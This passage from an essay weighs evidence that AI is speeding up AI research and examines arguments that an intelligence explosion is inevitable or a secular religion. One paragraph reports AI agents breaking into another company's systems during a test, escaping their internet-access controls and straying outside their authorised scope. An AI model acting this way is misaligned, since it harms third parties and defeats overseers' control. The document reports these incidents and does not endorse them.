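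The result is less certain than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up is also a judgement, which METR called substantially uncertain.

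Outsiders cannot check much of this, since METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying that revealing the exact causes would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. He also relayed METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

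Employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were accurate, it would be strange for the company's progress only to double, unless something other than staff time was limiting it. The simpler explanation is that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys, partly because earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. The same doubt applies to the 9 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from engineers' reports.

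Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to revise their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. If AI caused 80 per cent of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. They had not expected this speed-up so soon, and they now think an AI researcher good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably exist in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows the work down substantially. Such a slowdown would be a defeater in Chalmers's terms.

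### Which argument do the measurements test?

If AI made research 1.7 times faster and the multiplier then stayed at 1.7, growth would have a larger c but the same r, which would not by itself produce an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a reproduction number, like the one in epidemiology, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When the number is above 1, improvements amplify one another. A company can make rapid progress while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Estimating it would require tracking how the multiplier changes as models improve. METR's view that AI's contribution has grown over time is some evidence that the feedback is strengthening, but a single year at one company is very little evidence.

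Nearly all of this evidence concerns recursion. It supports Good's claim that machines can help build better machines, which he could only assert, and gives a first rough idea of how much they help. It doesn't yet show whether returns stay high enough for Chalmers's third premise, because the models doing the work are not generally more intelligent than the researchers directing them.

The time horizons cover only models released since 2019, so they are evidence about the recent part of the extrapolated trend, not about evolution in the Cambrian period. They do make it more plausible that software would follow once the hardware was fast enough, as Moravec assumed.

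Yudkowsky's argument from the history of optimization is the hardest to test this way. He predicts that the pace will change when a mind can redesign its own thinking, but today's models mostly help people train successors, in projects that last months. AI has entered research gradually so far, first completing short pieces of code and later running experiments under supervision. This is some evidence against an abrupt start, though a sharper change could still come when people are no longer needed for the most important steps.

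## Inevitability, technological choice and the charge of secular religion

David Chalmers predicted an intelligence explosion only if no defeater, such as a war or a ban, prevented it. Writers who speak of destiny leave that condition out, and many of their critics say their confidence comes from religion.

### Providence and progress

The philosopher Karl Löwith made the general case in the 1940s. In *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, he compares two books. Bishop Bossuet's *Discourse on Universal History* (1681) presented world history from the creation to Charlemagne as the work of divine providence. Voltaire began his essay of 1756 as a continuation, starting at Charlemagne, but he refuted Bossuet by explaining events through human will and reason. Yet in Löwith's view, the idea of progress that replaced providence still had history moving toward a fulfilment.

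Löwith thought that the Greeks and Romans did not see history as directed toward a goal. The historian Polybius came closest, presenting past events as leading to Rome's domination of the world. But Polybius also believed that states grow and decay in cycles, and he admired the Roman general Scipio for reflecting, after Carthage fell, that Rome would one day meet the same end. Löwith concluded that people can see history as unified and directed toward an ultimate meaning only if they presuppose a future goal, and that they learned to do so from the Hebrew prophets and Christianity. His book *Meaning in History* (1949) treats modern interpretations of history as derived from Christianity but anti-Christian in result.

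This is plausible for claims about what history *means*, but too strong for directional accounts in general. Daniel McShea, for example, could measure whether backbones had become more complex without assuming that they were evolving toward a goal.

Hans Blumenberg (1983) disputed Löwith's history in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, first published in German in 1966. He compared the charge of secularization to a claim that someone has seized church property. The claimant must identify the property and show that the church owned it and that somebody else took it. Blumenberg thought the charge failed this test when applied to the idea of progress. The Last Judgment breaks into history from outside, he argued, whereas progress extends into the future something that people can already see happening. And by the time the idea of progress arose, the end of the world inspired more dread than hope,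 so it is hard to see how expecting it could have turned into expecting progress.

He found other sources for the idea. Astronomers became more accurate by comparing much older observations with their own. Scientists who shared a method could build on one another's results across generations, and some seventeenth-century writers refused to treat the classics as models that nobody could equal. The early church had itself taken the concept of providence from Greek philosophy.

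Blumenberg uses the term "reoccupation" to explain how a modest idea about science and the arts became a doctrine of inevitable progress. Christianity had taught people to ask about the pattern of history as a whole, from creation to judgment. When they stopped accepting its answer, they kept asking the question and answered it with the idea of progress, although the evidence for progress had never covered the whole of history. This describes Kurzweil rather well. He has decent evidence that computing became cheaper, and he uses it to answer a question about everything from the Big Bang to the awakening of the universe.

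Blumenberg also denied that acceleration is an apocalyptic idea in disguise. In 1532 Martin Luther objected when his colleague Melanchthon allowed the world another four hundred years, since the Bible promised to shorten the time for the sake of the elect. Luther meant that there would be less time before the end. People who want faster progress hope to stay in the world and improve it, and they are impatient because the work takes longer than a lifetime. According to Blumenberg, people had first planned to use medicine to make lives long enough for the work, and turned to speed when this proved impracticable. Transhumanists have taken up both plans, and Blumenberg's account explains why the two go together without appealing to theology.

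Löwith and Blumenberg never debated face to face. Fernández (2021) writes in *Blumenberg, Worldmaking, and Belatedness* that the accepted view has favoured Blumenberg, though Sjoerd Griffioen has since read Löwith much more charitably. Detlaf, in *Karl Löwith's secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg's critique*, follows Griffioen in defending Löwith. For this report's question, Löwith and Blumenberg differ less than they seem to. Both thought Christianity had taught Europeans to ask what history as a whole means, but they disagreed about whether it had also supplied the modern answer.

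### Escalators and resurrections

In *Evolution as a Religion* (1985), the philosopher Mary Midgley brought the charge of secular religion against popular accounts of evolution. She described an "escalator" picture, in which life rises steadily along one line and will continue past us. Darwin's own picture was closer to a bush. One of her examples was the biologist William Day, who predicted that a superior species he called "Omega man" would emerge from our own. Midgley objected that people who make such prophecies claim the authority of biology, which contains no forecast of that kind. She did not think that a story must be false because it has religious force.

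In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the philosopher John Gray compared Kurzweil's hopes with those of the Bolsheviks who preserved Lenin's body, at least one of whom expected science to raise the dead. Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) makes the fullest comparison with religion. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt trapped in a bad world, expected a perfect one to replace it soon, and looked forward to living there in purified bodies. Geraci, a scholar of religion, found the same pattern in Moravec and Kurzweil, for whom the trap is the biological body and the purified body is a machine. Both rely on evolution, rather than God, to guarantee that the new world will come.

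The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn has held both religious and transhumanist hopes. In *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), she describes growing up as an evangelical Christian, losing her faith, and then becoming absorbed in Kurzweil's ideas. She has also pointed out that "transhuman" appeared in an 1814 English translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, where it described the change a soul undergoes in heaven.

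The usual reply, that an idea's origin does not show it to be false, is correct. Johannes Kepler put the sun at the centre of his astronomy partly because he thought it represented God the Father, but his laws of planetary motion hold because they fit the positions of the planets. Similarly, the falling cost of computing would be real even if every engineer's hope for it came from religion.

But the origins of a belief do matter when there is little other evidence for it. If people would believe in a coming paradise whether or not it was coming, then the fact that many clever people believe in it is hardly evidence. The resemblance that Geraci describes is a good reason to discount enthusiasm and ask which claims still stand without it. The claim that computing is getting cheaper does, but I doubt that claims about "the purpose of the universe" do.

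"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" (2012), by Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, makes a better argument because it hardly depends on where the belief came from. Fideistic belief rests on faith rather than reasons. The three classed the Singularity with miracles, as an event that is momentous, unseen and far off in time, and asked whether believers had either a sound proof or enough empirical evidence. They found neither, and concluded that believers were not entitled to their belief, but not that the Singularity would never happen.

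That complaint was fair in 2012, when believers could cite hardware trends and I. J. Good's argument but almost no measurements of machines speeding up AI research. Such measurements now exist. They do not establish that an intelligence explosion is coming, but raising one's estimate because of them is not an act of faith. Faith may well explain the view of someone who was certain in 2005 and is exactly as certain today.

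### A transhumanist on transhumanist optimism

The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, thinks his movement contradicts itself. In *Problems of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2010) says that transhumanists inherited from the Enlightenment both a faith that progress is inevitable and a scientific outlook that does not support that faith, since civilization may regress or humanity may die out.

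Hughes's chief example of faith in progress is the Marquis de Condorcet, whose *Sketch* of human progress came out in 1795. Condorcet thought that humanity had passed through nine stages and was entering a tenth, in which it would overcome oppression, ignorance and perhaps even death from disease. Even he attached conditions, writing that progress would never reverse as long as the earth kept its place in the system of the universe and no general cataclysm occurred. As a contrast, Hughes quotes Thomas Henry Huxley, Julian Huxley's grandfather, who wrote in 1888 that whether evolution changes an organism "upward or downward" depends on conditions.

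Hughes does not accuse every transhumanist. He notes that in a 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, Max More called a rapid change to posthuman life highly likely but not inevitable, and said that history since the Enlightenment had made him wary of all arguments that something is inevitable. Hughes also reports that the movement grew more cautious after the dot-com crash of 2000. In 2001 Nick Bostrom published a catalogue of ways in which human existence could end or go permanently wrong. In 2009, at Bostrom's urging, the board of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ rewrote the Transhumanist Declaration, and Hughes, who was a board member, voted for the change. The 1998 text had mentioned extinction but contained an equal warning against "ill-motivated technophobia". The new text made reducing existential risks an urgent priority and added that "not all change is progress."

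According to Hughes, Kurzweil argues that his trends are unstoppable because they continued through wars and depressions. This is evidence that computing can survive shocks of that size, but much weaker evidence that it can survive larger ones. It is also subject to the same selection effect as the evolution of intelligence, because nobody would be charting the trends if one of those wars had ended civilization.

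Pessimists about technology can be fatalists too. In an earlier essay, Hughes listed four errors that millennial movements tend to make: certainty of utopia, certainty of catastrophe, fatalism about human effort, and belief that a particular person or group has the magic to save everybody. He gives Kurzweil as an example of optimistic fatalism and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who was sure that AI would lead to deaths on a vast scale, as an example of pessimistic fatalism. In *Contradictions from the Enlightenment Roots of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2010) adds that although most transhumanists are atheists, their belief in the power of intelligence generates new theologies. The charge of secular religion therefore also comes from within transhumanism.

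The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of transhumanism, published a reply to Hughes that criticizes transhumanists for defining progress almost entirely as the removal of limits and offering no vision of what people should progress toward except more progress. This is nearly the opposite of Löwith's charge, since it faults them for having too little of a goal. Max More could answer that a free society should not settle in advance what everyone's longer life is for, and a commenter under the article says roughly that. I think the criticism has some force against transhumanism as a guide to living. But if it is right, much of the movement lacks the final goal that other critics attribute to it.

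### Certain, or only likely?

Hughes contrasts faith with uncertainty, and Fisher and Severini draw a similar distinction among "transformationalists", their term for people who expect AI to transform society. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, say that this is bound to happen, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, say that it is likely. But Fisher and Severini suspect that the weak version also involves teleology.

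Fisher and Severini point out that Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's style of argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) and relied instead on surveys of experts, from which he concluded that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. Only 31 per cent of the people invited to a recent survey had answered, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised. People who answer a survey about human-level AI are also likely to take the idea seriously already. Fisher and Severini infer that the surveys passed on Singularitarian expectations and made them seem scientifically credible.

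A later survey allows a rough check. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, which the pollsters did not run. Their combined forecast gave an even chance of human-level AI by about 2061, roughly two decades later than the median in Bostrom's surveys. Part of the gap may come from a stricter definition, but it is about what one would expect if Bostrom had asked an unusually optimistic crowd. (When Grace's team repeated the exercise in 2023, the date moved up to 2047.)

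The complaint about sampling is a good one, but the complaint about teleology fails because a biased estimate is still an estimate. A poll of only one football team's supporters would give too hopeful a prediction for Saturday's match, but that would not mean the match has a purpose. Bostrom wrote his book to warn that superintelligence might go very badly, which suggests he does not see it as an end toward which history ought to move. Fisher and Severini also describe Vinge's certainty as "teleological", but an outcome can be certain, like the cooling of an iron bar, without being a final end.

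Fisher and Severini have a stronger case with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division. They argue that in *The Coming Wave* (2023) he avoids talk of cosmic purpose only by turning "technology" into a kind of Promethean giant that lives out its own fate. We can test this by rewriting his claims without the giant, as Ernst Mayr rewrote biologists' purposive sentences. "Technology spreads" can become "people copy what works, and it gets cheaper as they make more of it" without losing its meaning. Fisher and Severini acknowledge that Suleyman himself cites such causes, including demand, production costs and executives' incentives. But these causes don't make the spread inevitable, because demand can disappear and governments can change incentives. Suleyman seems to know this, since he spends the last part of the book on how people might contain the technologies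 he describes. He overstates his certainty in places, but I would not say that he believes in a final end.

Fisher and Severini's most useful point is that if human-level AI ever becomes inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. If companies and states think that somebody is sure to build it, each has a reason to get there first.

### The bicycle

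Historians and sociologists of technology make the more basic objection that technology has no path of its own. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker gave the classic example in a 1984 paper on the bicycle. When the high-wheeled penny-farthing was in use, people disagreed about what it was and what was wrong with it, though in hindsight it is easily seen as a clumsy step towards the modern bicycle. Athletic young men saw it as a fast machine for showing off, and its danger was part of the appeal, while many women and older riders saw it as unsafe. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretative flexibility.

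The air-filled tyre shows how such disagreements end. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration, which did not trouble racing cyclists, and spectators laughed when it first appeared on a track. Once riders using it began to win, racers accepted it as a way to go faster, though it had not been designed for speed. It also gave other riders the comfort they wanted. Pinch and Bijker estimate that the low "safety" bicycle took 19 years, from 1879 to 1898, to become what everybody meant by a bicycle.

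Riders and makers had goals throughout this story, but the bicycle did not. That does not mean they could have settled on any design. The pedals of a penny-farthing turn the front wheel directly, so a wheel 1.5 metres across carries the rider about 4.7 metres per turn of the pedals, and the only way to go further per turn is to fit a bigger wheel. A chain with a two-to-one gear gives nearly the same distance with a wheel less than half the size. Once people could make good chains cheaply, the low bicycle had an advantage that did not depend on any social group's opinion of it. The social account explains why the change took two decades and who drove it, but it is less good at explaining why cyclists all over the world ended up with much the same machine.

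### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law, the most famous curve in the debate, also depended on people who had decided to follow it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. From the 1990s the semiconductor industry published roadmaps that set out what chips would have to achieve each year and which technical problems stood in the way. Manufacturers and their suppliers planned around these roadmaps because they expected to lose customers if they fell behind. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

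"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year from the early 1970s, but by 2014 sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for chips had therefore halved roughly every ten years. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that it halved about every 13 years.

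Fisher and Severini treat this as evidence against accelerating returns, and it does count against the idea that each advance makes the next one easier. It does not refute Kurzweil's forecast of computing power, because he also expected people to put more resources into a technology as it proved worthwhile, and the 18-fold increase is an example of that. But the smooth line on the chart then depends on people deciding each year to spend more, so it does not show that the technology advances by itself.

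Moore's law is one of the few trends in the literature that comes close to having a goal in the strict sense. Firms compared their progress with a stated target and corrected the difference, which is what Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow meant by teleological behaviour. The goal belonged to the industry, which could give it up. Kurzweil's partial answer is that computing power per dollar had been growing exponentially since about 1900, long before anybody published a roadmap for it. The target cannot explain that earlier growth. Demand for faster calculation from census offices, insurers and armies probably explains much of it, but that demand also came from human purposes.

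### Can anyone stop?

If people make these choices, it seems they could choose differently. The strongest reply is Vinge's argument from competition. He wrote in 1993 that automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban would merely ensure that somebody else got them first. The outcome could then be nearly certain even though every step toward it was voluntary.

Suppose that ten companies could each build some dangerous machine, and that each has an even chance of deciding not to. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refrain is one in 1,024. An enforceable agreement would change those odds by linking their decisions. Countries agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and mostly kept to the agreement. That was an easier case, since substitutes were available and nobody expected the chemicals to provide a military advantage.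 So when actors compete to build something, one of them changing its mind is unlikely to prevent the outcome, but an agreement that all of them keep is much more likely to.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The decision clearly illustrates Vinge's argument about competition, though it is only a small test of it.

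Fisher and Severini quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing the future in 2021 as "unstoppable". Five years later, OpenAI paused some of its own AI development. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent slipped past the controls on its internet access, OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

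On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, the only one of the three measures a company can take without slowing down alongside its rivals, and Altman promised to match it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay, and Google announced one on 30 September, within a week of OpenAI's wider pause. The day before, according to the Associated Press, President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. That same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

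These events count against the idea that technology advances by itself, because a company that wanted to stop did stop, at least for a while. They fit Vinge's argument quite well, because the other companies carried on, but they do not show that the race is inevitable. OpenAI paused alone, in response to particular failures, and intended to resume. Nobody has yet tried a slowdown binding on all the leading companies and governments. Trump's refusal is one reason, but it was an elected official's decision, and a different president might decide differently.

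### Who gains from talk of destiny

Telling people that they have no choice can also discourage them from making one. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that a group of related ideologies drives the race to build human-level AI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, in which Julian Huxley was prominent, and say that promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both draw money and attention away from people harmed by present systems. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and they recommend building systems with a defined purpose.

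Torres's views on transhumanism have changed considerably. In a 2009 essay, published under another name and discussed at some length by Hughes, Torres argued that technology was increasing our power to destroy ourselves, that transhumanists selected evidence of progress and ignored the rest, and that people before modern times were probably at least as happy as we are. But Torres still defended transhumanism, both on moral grounds and as less dangerous than trying to give up technology.

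Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already answered an earlier version of the TESCREAL argument in 2023. They objected that it lumps together people with very different politics, including social democrats like Hughes, and makes them look like a conspiracy. This seems right to me about the bundle as a whole. Some effective altruists want to slow AI down, while effective accelerationists want to speed it up, so they cannot all be following a single ideology. The same reply applies to the link to eugenics as to the link to Christianity. Huxley's eugenics is a good reason to ask what present-day transhumanists mean by improving people, but they have to answer only for their own proposals.

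Neither the engineering point nor the political one depends on this history. In an essay that Hughes published in 2005, Dale Carrico wrote that the idea of progress as a natural force tends to become a fable that powerful people tell themselves to deny luck's part in their success and justify how they behave afterwards. An executive who says that automation is coming whatever anybody does has excused himself from explaining why his own company is introducing it. This is true whether or not he believes what he says, and even if he turns out to be right.

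Blumenberg gave a reason to think some ideas of progress are more dangerous than others. If history had a final goal, the people who claimed to know it could treat everybody else as a means of reaching it. Endless progress gives no generation that right, because no generation is the goal the others lived to reach. By that standard, More's receding goals are safer than Kurzweil's destiny. But Blumenberg also saw a drawback in endless progress, since each person works for a future he will not live to enjoy. Transhumanists who hope to live indefinitely are perhaps the only believers in progress who expect to enjoy that future themselves.
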